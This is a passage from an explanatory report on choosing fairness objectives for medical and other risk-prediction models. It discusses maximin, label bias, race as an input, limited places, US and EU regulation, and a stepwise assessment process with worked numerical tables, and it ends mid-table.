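They can also defend the focus on groups, since Rawls himself illustrated the principle with social classes and a "representative man" who is worst off. Hertweck and colleagues give an example in which looking only at individuals would miss inequality between groups. Six people earn hourly wages of €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60. In one version, group A earns €10, €30 and €50, and group B earns the rest. In the other, group B has the three lowest wages. The worst-off individual earns €10 in both versions, but the lower group average is €30 in the first and €20 in the second. To detect such patterns, Hertweck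 and colleagues suggest checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5% of people.

The best answer to the objection that error isn't welfare is to apply maximin to welfare directly. In Baumann's example, cancer patients are expected to die within a year. A new drug relieves the burden of the disease for that year but gives some patients serious side effects. Baumann measures welfare in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is the loss of a year of full health. The loss is 0 if the drug works without side effects, 0.4 without the drug, and 0.8 with the drug and side effects. Treatment is therefore worthwhile only for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Fewer minority patients meet this condition, so fewer get the drug.

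To see what happens when a hospital equalises treatment rates, suppose that 60% of majority patients and 20% of minority patients have an 80% chance of avoiding side effects, and that everyone else has a 30% chance:

| Rule | Majority treated | Minority treated | DALYs lost per majority patient | DALYs lost per minority patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if the chance is at least 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.256 | 0.352 |
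| Treat 40% of each group | 40% | 40% | 0.304 | 0.384 |

Under equal rates, some majority patients miss a drug that would probably have helped them, and some minority patients get one that will probably harm them. A maximin rule avoids this because it gives the minority a loss of 0.352, the smallest any policy can achieve. Baumann suggests that maximin may suit health decisions because people are risk-averse about their health.

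The example is a good argument against equal treatment rates, but a weaker one for Rawls's maximin rule. A utilitarian would choose the same policy, since doctors can decide on each patient separately and neither group has to lose for the other to gain. The example also doesn't support minimising the highest group *error*, because it applies the maximin rule to the effects of treatment and assumes the probabilities are accurate.

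### Does raising a patient's error count as harm?

Cai and colleagues argue that giving up accuracy for fairness in healthcare violates two duties of medical ethics: beneficence, or doing what is best for patients, and non-maleficence, or doing no harm. This argument is convincing against levelling down, because some patients lose and none gain. It is less clear what the duties imply when reducing one group's error means increasing another's.

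Harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the argument depends on which model is used for comparison. Cai and colleagues use the pooled model, produced by standard training on everyone's data. But standard training already favours the largest groups. In the earlier two-group example, it predicted 12% for everyone, close to the risk of the larger group, A. Raising the prediction to 20% increases A's error by 0.0096 and lowers B's by 0.0224, so A is worse off than under standard training. If the team had started with the 20% model, however, switching to standard training would have made B lose more than twice as much per patient as A gained. Harsanyi's remark about resources applies to both groups, since neither has a prior right to the model that suits it best.

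Once a hospital uses a model, its patients can lose the benefit it gives them. Before then, it is more natural to compare the model with the care patients would get without it. A less accurate prediction is then a smaller benefit rather than a harm, unless it leads to worse care than that.

With a treatment threshold of 20% in the same example, the worst-group objective led to harmful treatment for group A, while standard training left group B without a treatment that would have helped. People who think causing harm is worse than failing to help have a reason to prefer standard training in this case. But when the larger group has the higher risk, standard training can overstate the smaller group's risk and expose its members to needless treatment, which gives the same people a reason to oppose it.

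Raising a group's predictions above its actual risk is also dishonest. A doctor might tell a patient in group A that their risk is 30% when the developers know it is about 10%. The patient can't give informed consent to treatment based on that number, even if the distortion helps someone else. Using accurate predictions and openly choosing different thresholds would avoid the deception, although the thresholds would still need a justification.

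Beneficence alone can't settle the choice, because developers choose one model for many patients, and the best model for one group may not be best for another. The Beauchamp and Childress textbook, which Cai and colleagues cite for the duties to do good and to do no harm, also lists justice among its principles. The duty to do no harm is a strong reason to reject levelling down and needless treatment, but it doesn't justify treating standard training as the default.

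## Which features of an application decide the objective?

A team should usually aim to estimate each patient's risk accurately when there is enough treatment for everyone and both kinds of error hurt the patient, as with statins. The case for limiting or balancing group errors is stronger when patients compete for places, or when an institution and the people it decides about want to avoid different mistakes. In every setting, the team first needs reliable outcome data.

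### Can the team trust the recorded outcome?

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the commercial tool that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Removing the tool's bias against Black patients would raise their share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, which means the tool was missing more than half of the Black patients it should have selected.

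An invented example shows why a different training objective would not have solved this. Suppose 20% of patients in groups A and B have a disease, but doctors record it in 90% of A's cases and only 60% of B's. A model with group as its only input learns the recorded rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded rate, and the model's prediction | 18% | 12% |
| Brier score on recorded outcomes | 0.148 | 0.106 |
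| Brier score on true outcomes | 0.160 | 0.166 |

Standard training and minimax regret both produce these predictions, since no other prediction fits the records better for either group. A team looking for the worst-off group would pick A because its measured error is higher, even though the model understates B's risk by four times as much as A's. Equalising measured error without changing A's prediction would require raising B's to about 32%, far above the true risk.

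As a partial exception, a team that knows from other evidence that the disease is equally common in both groups could reduce B's disadvantage by requiring equal average predictions. But the improvement would come from that evidence, which the team could instead use to correct the outcome data directly.

*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) found the same problem in real data on diabetes. The data came from a US health survey that gave participants a blood test and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. A model trained only on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though its inputs included race and ethnicity. People who see a doctor less often are less likely to get a diagnosis, so the model partly learned who had access to care. The researchers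 could detect this only because they had the blood tests, which they then used instead of diagnoses to define the outcome.

Sometimes a team has no better outcome to predict than cost. For these cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a workaround that uses only markers of current health as inputs. It leaves out demographic details and past spending, which mostly reflect access to care among equally sick patients. The resulting model predicts health needs more accurately but costs less accurately, so a team that judged it by its error in predicting costs would reject it.

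### Is group membership an acceptable input?

When the outcome data are reliable, including group membership as a model input often removes the conflict between groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested this on about 18,000 adults from the same survey, using age, body mass index (BMI), and race and ethnicity to estimate diabetes risk. They assumed that screening is worthwhile when the risk is at least 1.5%.

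Without race and ethnicity, the model estimated a risk of about 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, when the actual rate among such patients was close to 2%. It estimated a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5, when the actual rate was 1.3%. Doctors following the model would screen the White patient when they should screen the Asian patient instead. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would get a screening they could expect to leave them worse off. Including race and ethnicity corrected these errors.

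These percentages are shares of decisions that change, and many of those decisions involve patients whose risk is close to the screening threshold. A threshold of 1.5% treats the benefit of detecting one case as equal to the harm of about 66 needless screenings. Screening 1,000 patients with a 2% risk therefore finds 20 cases, while the needless screenings offset the benefit of about 15, leaving a net gain of 5. If the patients' risk is 1.3%, there is a net loss equivalent to 2 cases. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that the benefits of leaving race out may sometimes outweigh losses of this kind.

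The best-known case against race as an input is *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), by Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones. They argue that race is a poor proxy for genetic differences, and that differences in the data may result from racism or unequal care. A model that adjusts for race can make these inequalities look natural and pass them on to future patients. One of their examples is a heart failure score that added three points for patients who were not Black. Black patients therefore appeared less likely to die in hospital, which could lead doctors to give them less intensive care. Vyas and colleagues allow some uses of race, but they want developers to show that the adjustment rests on good evidence, has a plausible mechanism, and would reduce health inequities.

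Since then, developers have removed race from several widely used equations, with different consequences in each case.

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The standard US equation used to multiply the result by 1.159 for Black patients. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9, just above 20, the level at which US patients can start building up time on the transplant waiting list. In 2021, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues published a version that doesn't use race. The old equation typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one typically underestimates it by 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimates it by 3.9 in others.

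The new equation looks much like levelling down if only the size of the errors is considered, because Black patients' error hardly changed and everyone else's grew. Its justification has to come from the direction of the errors. Overestimating kidney function can delay a referral or a transplant, while underestimating it tends to bring them forward. But an underestimate can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug that the kidneys clear, so the new equation isn't better for every decision. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups.

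Older reference equations gave lower expected lung volumes for Black patients, so the same measurement counted as healthier in a Black patient than in a White one. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of reference values for everyone. This change may make it easier for a Black patient to qualify for specialist care or disability payments, but it can count against one who needs lung surgery or applies for a job that requires a minimum lung function.

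The heart-risk equations that preceded PREVENT had separate versions for Black and White adults. PREVENT doesn't use race, but the Californian data on Korean adults showed that leaving race out doesn't guarantee good calibration in every ethnic group.

As with the kidney equation, it seems reasonable to replace race with a better measurement where one exists. Where none exists, a team has to compare the harm from making worse decisions without race with the harm from using it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues recommend checking calibration in each group either way. The objection to using race doesn't automatically extend to age or sex, which few people want to remove from heart-risk equations.

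### Should the task be equally hard in every group?

A gap in error rates is more informative for some tasks than for others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. There is no obvious reason why Black speakers should be harder to transcribe, so the gap suggests a defect, probably too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data.

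In risk prediction, error rates may differ between groups even if the model has no defect. When doctors screen everyone with a diabetes risk of 1.5% or more, they miss 1.7% of the White patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1% of the Asian patients who do, because more White patients have risks near or below the threshold. To bring both rates to 0.7%, doctors would have to lower the threshold to 0.9% for White patients and raise it to 2.5% for Asian patients, although screening is worthwhile from 1.5% in both groups.

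Reading an X-ray is more like transcribing speech. The fracture is already there, and a model that misses it more often in one group may have been trained on too few images of that group. Comparing error rates between groups is therefore a sensible way to look for defects in diagnostic models, although some differences have other causes. For example, a fracture may be harder to see in an older patient's bones.

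### Are places limited?

Prescribing a statin to one patient doesn't prevent another from getting one. In a care programme with 100 places, however, admitting one patient excludes another, so the order of the scores matters more than their accuracy. If a model doubles everyone's predicted risk, the same 100 patients get in. But if it overstates risk by a tenth in only one group, a patient in that group with a 19% risk gets a score of 20.9% and moves ahead of a patient in another group with a 20% risk. This error adds less than 0.0004 to the lower-risk patient's expected Brier score.

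Even perfectly calibrated scores can produce a very uneven allocation when records are more informative about one group than another. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, analyse this case mathematically. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and 100 in each group will have a crisis that the programme could prevent. A's records single out 100 patients with a risk of 55% and put the rest at 5%. B's records contain nothing useful, so everyone in B has a risk of 10%. Three rules give very different results:

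| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | Crises prevented in A | Crises prevented in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the most crises | 100 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 27.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| Max-min fairness | 15 | 85 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17 |

Max-min fairness is the worst-group objective applied to benefits, so it makes the smaller of the two groups' benefits as large as possible. It gives most of the places to B because each place prevents fewer crises there. Equal opportunity leads to the same allocation here, since crises are equally common in both groups. The loss in crises prevented grows when the outcome is rarer. With 10,000 patients and 100 crises in each group, max-min fairness would give B 98 of the places and prevent about 2 crises instead of 55. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the relative loss has no upper limit.

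Proportional fairness multiplies each group's share of patients by the logarithm of its benefit per member, and maximises the sum over all groups. With two groups of equal size, this is the same as maximising the product of their benefits. No group can end up with nothing, because the product would be zero, and halving one group's benefit is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the other's. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, for two groups of equal size, proportional fairness always keeps at least half of the greatest possible total benefit. They also propose a version of equal opportunity that compares each group's benefit with what it would get if it had all the places. In the example, giving all the places to A would prevent 55 crises and giving them all to B would prevent 10, so an even split gives each group half of its maximum.

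Even with a guarantee of half, the loss can be large. In the example, 22 or 23 more people have a preventable crisis under proportional fairness. Better records would help B more than any of these rules. If B's records were as informative as A's, an even split would prevent 55 crises, as many as the rule that ignores fairness, and 27 or 28 of them would be in B.

People may accept some loss of efficiency for a more even allocation. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 US adults how a fictional city should distribute free rides to court, which help people avoid jail for missing a hearing. Black residents lived farther away on average, so their rides cost more. Only 19% of respondents chose the most efficient option, which kept 730 people out of jail and gave Black residents 30% of the rides. The most popular option split the rides equally and kept 710 people out of jail. That loss is under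 3%, so the survey is weak evidence about whether people would accept the much larger losses in the care programme example.

Patients in emergency triage also compete, but for time rather than places. If a model overstates urgency in one group, patients in other groups wait longer. This is consistent with Cava Lab's suggestion that fair priority matters more in triage. Fair priority requires scores that mean the same thing in every group. In a disaster or pandemic, hospitals may switch to crisis standards of care. HHS, the US health department, describes these standards as aiming for the best outcome for a group of patients rather than focusing on an individual.

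### Who bears the cost of each error?

In screening, a missed disease and a needless test both hurt the patient, so the patient and a conscientious clinic both want an accurate risk estimate. In lending, the two kinds of error hurt different people. The lender loses money when a borrower defaults, and an applicant who would have repaid is hurt when the lender rejects the application.

Suppose a lender earns $5 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $45 on each default. It will then reject everyone with a default risk above 10%. Of 100 applicants with a risk of 12%, 88 would have repaid, but their loss does not enter the lender's calculation. The formula for a treatment threshold has the same form, except that there the gain and the harm both belong to the patient. A perfectly accurate credit model can therefore still serve its users much better than the people it scores. (The interests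 aren't completely opposed, since a default also hurts the borrower.)

This makes group error rates useful in a way they mostly aren't in screening. A lender that is unsure who will repay may protect itself by rejecting creditworthy applicants. A ceiling on the share of creditworthy applicants it rejects in each group would limit how much it can do this to any group. The relaxed version of MinimaxFair can impose such a ceiling without the finished model using group membership as an input. Diana and colleagues note that this matters in credit and insurance, where using group membership to make predictions can be illegal.

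Accurate risk estimates still matter when interests conflict. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues explain that in criminal justice, tools that ignore gender tend to overestimate women's risk of reoffending, so a court that relies on them may jail women whose actual risk is much lower than their scores. Calibration protects these women, though a defendant with a high actual risk might prefer a less accurate score.

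Child welfare agencies use models to predict which children are at risk of harm at home. Diana and colleagues argue that levelling down is hard to defend here, because most of the families are disadvantaged. They suggest minimising the highest group error instead of equalising errors, but standard training also avoids levelling down. The interests are also harder to separate than in screening, because a missed case leaves a child in danger, while a false alarm exposes a family to an investigation that can harm both the parents and the child. Agencies also learn only about cases that somebody reports, so a closely observed group may have a higher recorded rate of harm than an equally safe group that officials rarely visit.

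Medicine can have the same conflicts. An insurer that uses a model to refuse to pay for expensive treatment is in much the same position as the lender, so a team shouldn't assume that both kinds of error hurt the patient just because the prediction is medical.

### What does the law require?

The 2024 US rule on clinical algorithms is part of the regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces its general ban on discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), providers must also make reasonable efforts both to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

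PREVENT uses age and sex, so both duties cover it. Neither duty would cover a tool that predicted costs from medical records and used none of the listed characteristics, although the general ban would still apply. The duties therefore apply mainly to a tool's inputs, while the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found came from the choice of outcome to predict.

McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* describes a broad definition of covered tools, which includes those that recommend care or determine eligibility but excludes those for scheduling or staffing. The definition covers a model that selects patients for a care programme, but not one that a hospital uses only to plan nurses' shifts. HHS has not prescribed particular steps for identifying risks, and the duties don't specify which training objective a hospital should use.

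Providers have had to comply since May 2025, when the American College of Radiology was already describing HHS's enforcement plans as unclear. Three later developments affect the rule:

- In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that concern gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists them, and the provision on clinical algorithms isn't on the list. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections that cover race, age and disability.
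- In July 2026, HHS ended liability for unintentional discriminatory effects under Title VI, an older civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 borrows its grounds of discrimination from that law, so hospitals may now dispute whether a racial gap in a model's errors is enough to violate the rule.
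- The same change removed a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race in order to reach groups they were not serving adequately. Reserving places for a racial group, or giving it a separate threshold, is now harder to defend legally.

Hospitals may also find it harder to learn what a purchased tool contains. Developers of certified health software have had to provide "model cards" for predictive tools, which a letter from the California Attorney General (2026) compares to nutrition labels. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, proposed ending this requirement. Its final rule cut 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven others, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). A hospital that needs this information would be wise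 to require it in its contract with the developer.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead puts most duties on developers. Its high-risk category includes any AI system that is a medical device requiring outside assessment, as well as systems for emergency patient triage, eligibility for public healthcare services, and credit scoring. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, disclose the system's accuracy, and make human oversight possible. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which makes it easier to check errors by group. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August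 2028 respectively, at the latest. Like the US rule, the Act does not prescribe a fairness measure.

### Six settings compared

The objectives in this table are starting points that assume reliable outcome data. A change in supply or in the available measurements could alter any of them.

| Setting | Objective it favours | Main reason | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statin choice | Accurate risk for each patient, with calibration checked in every group | There is enough of the drug, and both errors hurt the patient | Vyas and colleagues would question race as an input even if it improved calibration |
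| Emergency triage | Accurate ranking by urgency across all groups | Patients compete for time | Lett and colleagues also lower the highest group's false negative rate when predicting admissions |
| X-ray diagnosis | Lowest error for the worst-off group, without raising any other group's error | The finding is already present, so a gap may reveal a defect | Singh and colleagues' results suggest that standard training is usually enough |
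| Limited care programme | Ranking by need, possibly with proportional fairness | Places are limited, and some groups have less informative records | Harsanyi would maximise the total benefit, and HHS objects to racial balancing |
| Child welfare | Lowest error for the worst-off group, with a ceiling on false alarms | Most families are disadvantaged, so levelling down helps nobody | Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider error rates a poor guide where risks differ between groups |
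| Lending | Accurate risk, with a ceiling on wrongful rejections in every group | Lender and applicant want to avoid different errors | Lenders, who would bear the cost of additional defaults |

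## How should a team decide before it applies a mitigation?

A gap in error between groups may result from chance in a small sample or mistakes in the records, or it may be a difference that no model could remove. A team should find out which of these explains the gap, and whether the gap affects anyone's care, before it changes the training objective.

| Step | What to produce | Sign of a problem |
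|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision | A sentence saying who acts on the score, how, and from what risk | Doctors disagree about the threshold or ignore the score |
| 2. Check the recorded outcome | Its error rate in each group, from a manual review | Records miss more cases in one group |
| 3. Choose the groups | A list that clinicians and patients help to write | Groups join the list after the team has seen the results |
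| 4. Measure performance | Calibration, AUC and net benefit by group, with confidence intervals | The intervals include both good and unacceptable results |
| 5. Find the cause of any gap | Learning curves and comparisons between models | Several causes still fit the results |
| 6. List the options | Remedies for that cause, plus leaving the model alone | Every option is a training method |
| 7. Compare the options | The same measures for every group, on new patients | The average improves while one group's net benefit falls |
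| 8. List changed recommendations | Patients who gain or lose a treatment, by group | Simply retraining the old model changes as many |
| 9. Record the decision | Who gains, who loses, and why that is acceptable | The record names no losers, although some patients lose |
| 10. Monitor | Dates, measures and limits that trigger a review | Nobody is responsible for acting on the results |

### The decision, the outcome and the groups

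Suppose nurses refer patients to a preventive clinic when their predicted risk is 20% or more, and the clinic has room for everyone. The team then knows that errors matter mainly near the 20% threshold, that patients don't compete for places, and that a needless referral counts a quarter as much as a case found. If wards actually use thresholds between 10% and 30%, the team has to check errors across that whole range.

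Next, the team needs to know whether the recorded outcomes are accurate enough to judge the model by. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predict deaths in intensive care, failure of transplanted kidneys, and urgency in an emergency department. A manual check suggested that about 30% of the urgency labels were wrong, which makes any comparison between groups on that task hard to interpret. A team can estimate its own label error rate by reviewing a random sample of records from each group. With 100 records per group and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about six percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 10% from 30% but not from 15%.

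A team can't find patients who never entered the data by reviewing records. Pfohl and colleagues show that a good model still works for the intended patients if entry depended only on the model's inputs. If entry depended on the outcome, the predicted risks can be wrong, and the team can't detect this from the data. For example, a hospital might know the outcome only for patients who came back for a follow-up test. If people with mild symptoms stay away, the model will overstate risk, especially in groups where people with mild symptoms stay away most often.

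Clinicians and patients can suggest groups that developers would miss, and these needn't be demographic. Roller and colleagues, for example, also looked at people whose transplanted kidney came from a deceased donor and emergency patients with no recorded age. Combined groups, such as older Black women, matter too, but five ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands already make 30 combinations. Even if no real gaps existed, 95% confidence intervals would show a gap in one or two of these on average. The team should therefore choose the groups before the analysis and check any gap it later finds in other groups on new patients.

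### How much can a small group show?

Suppose the model gives 200 patients in group B a risk of about 15%, but 60 of them, or 30%, have the outcome. The 95% confidence interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200),

or about 24% to 36%. The whole interval is above 20%, so the clinic should be seeing these patients. If there were only 20 such patients and 6 had the outcome, the rate would again be 30%, but the interval would run from about 10% to 50%. That settles nothing, since their risk could be well below the threshold or far above it.

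This uncertainty also applies to the benefit of a correction. Referring all 200 patients has an estimated net benefit of 25 true positives, because the harm of 140 needless referrals offsets the benefit of finding 35 of the 60 cases. At the ends of the interval, the net benefit is about 10 or 40, so the correction helps either way. With 20 patients, the net benefit could range from a loss of 2.5 to a gain of 7.5. A team needs more patients when the observed rate is closer to the 20% threshold. The interval around an observed rate of 30% excludes 20% with about 80 patients or more, but a rate of 22% would require about 1,650.

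Individual predictions are also less certain for patients from small groups. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, show how to estimate this uncertainty before training. One of their examples uses data on kidney injury in intensive care. With ethnicity as an input and 795 training patients, the 95% range around a predicted risk would be 35 percentage points wide for the average Asian patient and 13 for the average White patient. The average chance of landing on the wrong side of a 10% risk threshold would be 19% for Asian patients and 10% for White patients. Riley and colleagues assumed the effect of ethnicity instead of estimating it, but the problem is general because a model needs enough patients from a group to learn that group's risk.

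Leaving ethnicity out and assuming 511 training patients gave ranges that averaged 17 points for both groups. These equal averages don't show that the model is fairer, because the calculation includes only the uncertainty from limited data, not the error from leaving out an input that helps to predict risk.

### Which measures to report

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* recommends comparing both AUC and calibration between groups, as well as net benefit when the model guides a clear decision. It also recommends a calibration plot for each group, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in a single number. For example, in *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the ratio of observed to expected events was 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients, but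 the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 1.5 percentage points for Black patients and between 0.8 and 1.2 for the others.

When places are limited, the team also needs to know how patients from different groups rank against each other. An AUC calculated within each group doesn't measure this. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often the model correctly ranks a patient from one group against a patient from another.

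Roller and colleagues' results on predicting deaths in intensive care show that subgroup reporting is both useful and difficult. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over all thresholds. Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the group's death rate.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | AUPRC | 95% interval |
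|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,099 | 359 | 61% | |
| Men | 1,732 | 193 | 65% | 59–72% |
| Women | 1,367 | 166 | 57% | 50–66% |
| White | 2,229 | 253 | 62% | 56–67% |
| Black | 270 | 24 | 45% | 23–63% |
| Hispanic | 106 | 8 | 77% | 43–99% |

The score for Black women was only 36%, which the overall figure of 61% would have hidden, but the 36% is based on fewer than 24 deaths. Of the differences that Roller and colleagues tested, only the one between White and Black patients was statistically significant. They used a one-sided test, and the published intervals suggest a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors, which is close to the threshold for significance.

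AUPRC is also a poor choice for comparing groups. The *Critical appraisal* review advises against it because it favours groups in which the outcome is more common, and 11% of White patients died compared with 9% of Black patients. A threshold with 62% precision at an 11% death rate would have about 55% precision at a 9% death rate if its true and false positive rates stayed the same. The difference in death rates might therefore explain 7 points of the 17-point gap between White and Black patients, but probably not the whole gap. These results are a good reason to investigate further, starting with calibration and more data, before deciding whether to retrain.

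### Finding the cause

Of the three parts of error that Chen and colleagues distinguish, variance points to too few data, bias to an unsuitable model and noise to uninformative features. To test for too few data, a team trains the model on growing numbers of patients and plots each group's error on new ones. Chen and colleagues fit a curve of the form

error = α*n*^(−β) + δ,

where *n* is the number of training patients and δ is the level at which the error would settle. Suppose B's error is 0.130 with 500 patients, 0.115 with 2,000 and 0.1075 with 8,000, heading for 0.100. If A's error has settled at 0.080, more data would reduce the gap but leave 0.020 of it. The final level is hard to estimate from small samples, so the team shouldn't rely on a long extrapolation. It can also retrain on resampled data. If B's predictions vary much more than A's, B probably has too few patients.

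To test whether the model is unsuitable, the team trains a more flexible one on the same patients. Noise is the same for both models, so any lasting difference in error comes from how well they fit and how much they vary with the training data. If group B's error falls, the original model was too rigid, but if it rises, B may have too few patients for the flexible model. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, training separate models for each group increased error in both groups for that reason. Adding group membership as an input is a simpler test, but it can miss a problem. Pfohl and colleagues found that, in census data on income, adding this input did not correct the predictions for people in the "Other" ethnic category, while separate models did.

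If neither more data nor another model helps, the features are probably uninformative. A rough check is to find patients with nearly identical records and see how often their outcomes differ. Such estimates can be unreliable. In Chen and colleagues' income data, one method gave an upper bound of 4% on the lowest possible error for men, while another gave a lower bound of 10%. Both methods indicated more noise for men than for women.

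It helps to find the kinds of patients for whom the error gap between groups is largest. Chen and colleagues sorted intensive-care patients by the topics in their clinical notes. Error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups among cancer patients, and from 5% to 20% among heart patients. A team could then ask oncologists what the notes leave out, which is more useful than asking for "better data".

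A gap in error between groups can also come from a different mix of patients. Suppose error is 0.05 for low-risk patients and 0.20 for high-risk patients, whatever their group. If 80% of A and 40% of B are low-risk, A's error is 0.08 and B's is 0.14. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population to match B's mix. The reweighted error here is 0.14, the same as B's, so the mix explains the entire gap. If B's actual error were 0.16, the remaining 0.02 would need another explanation. This comparison can't detect a poor model if it is equally poor for similar patients in both groups.

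### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the team finds | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| B's error keeps falling with more training data | Too few data | More patients from B |
| A more flexible model helps B on new patients | Unsuitable model | A more flexible or partly shared model |
| Similar records in B have very different outcomes, and no model does better | Poor features | Better measurements |
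| The ranking is good, but B's risks are too high or too low | Miscalibration | Recalibration |
| Reweighting to B's mix of patients removes the gap | Different patients | None, if the model fits well |

How much data a team needs depends on the decision the model will inform. For a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes, Riley and colleagues calculated that 9,126 patients would be needed for everyone's 95% range to be at most ten percentage points wide. With the proposed treatment threshold of 6%, they considered 453 patients enough. The least common type of patient would then have a risk of 49% with a range from 28% to 70%, which is entirely above the threshold. With a threshold of 20%, they suggested about 1,224 patients. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* recommends checking these quick calculations by simulation because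 they are less reliable for small samples.

A partly shared model is a compromise between one model for everyone and a separate model for each group. *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations* (Do, Nandi and colleagues, 2021) gave each age group its own logistic regression but penalised differences between the groups' coefficients. The study predicted deaths among 11,594 patients with COVID-19, of whom 8% were 85 or older. In the fitted model, a higher body mass index raised the risk for younger patients but not for the oldest, a difference that a single shared coefficient couldn't represent. Dementia was too rare among patients aged 50 to 64 for a separate model to learn its effect, so sharing information between groups helped there.

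| Model | AUC, ages 50–64 | AUC, 85 and over |
|---|---|---|
| One common model | 85.5% | 65.9% |
| Separate models | 83.8% | 64.9% |
| One model with a parity penalty | 84.7% | 66.0% |
| Partly shared model | 85.2% | 67.2% |

The partly shared model gave the oldest patients the best result while barely worsening the result for the youngest. But the gain of 1.3 points is modest, and each test set had only about 280 patients aged 85 or over. The model also included a parity penalty, so the gain may not be due entirely to the sharing.

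Recalibration can make a useless model useful without adding new features. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* describes a model for low blood sodium in older adults that had no net benefit at any threshold before recalibration. Afterwards, at a threshold of 0.2%, it had a net benefit of about two true positives per 10,000 people screened. But applying the same correction to everyone left predictions for people aged 65 to 69 about 1.5 times too high, so the team should check each group again after recalibrating.

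Sometimes the best option is abstention, giving no score to patients for whom the model's predictions are too uncertain. Riley and colleagues argue that nobody should use a model for individuals if its risk estimates are unacceptably uncertain. In the emergency data from Roller and colleagues, the model recognised 86% of the most urgent cases overall but 67% when the patient's age was missing. The second figure is based on only six patients, which is itself a reason for caution. Abstention often affects small groups, who then get none of the model's benefit, so the team needs to say what care these patients will get instead and when it expects to have enough data.

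### When to change the objective

If these remedies are unavailable or insufficient, a team may consider changing the objective. Training for the worst-off group is reasonable when:

- the recorded outcome is reliable
- the groups have similar noise floors
- the model can't use group membership to predict each group's risk accurately
- lower error would improve the worst-off group's care.

A network that looks for fractures in X-rays might meet all four conditions. The worst-off group must also be large enough that its high error is unlikely to be due to chance. The *Critical appraisal* review warns that worst-group measures are sensitive to a single small group with poor results, and that using them can lead to levelling down.

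A ceiling on group error, as in the relaxed version of MinimaxFair, is better when noise floors differ between groups or when clinicians can say what minimum performance every group needs. The review also favours a minimum acceptable performance for all groups over equality pursued regardless of the consequences. One way to set the minimum is to measure how well doctors do without the model. If doctors working alone miss 15% of fractures, a model that misses 20% in some group shouldn't replace their judgement there, even if it does well on average.

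The team should leave the model unchanged if the gap doesn't affect anyone's care. It should do the same if the gap comes from noise or the mix of patients, provided every group still does better with the model than without it, or if the team can't tell from the data whether a change would help or harm. In all three cases, the team should publish the model's limits.

### Comparing gains and losses

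In the clinic example, suppose group A has 1,800 patients with a score of 15% whose actual risk is also 15%. The 200 patients in B have the same score but a risk of 30%. A new test could divide all 2,000 into patients with a risk of 10% and patients with a risk of 50%. Net benefit is in true positives, relative to leaving the model alone:

| Option | New referrals in A | New referrals in B | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B |
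|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalibrate for B | 0 | 200 | 0 | +25 |
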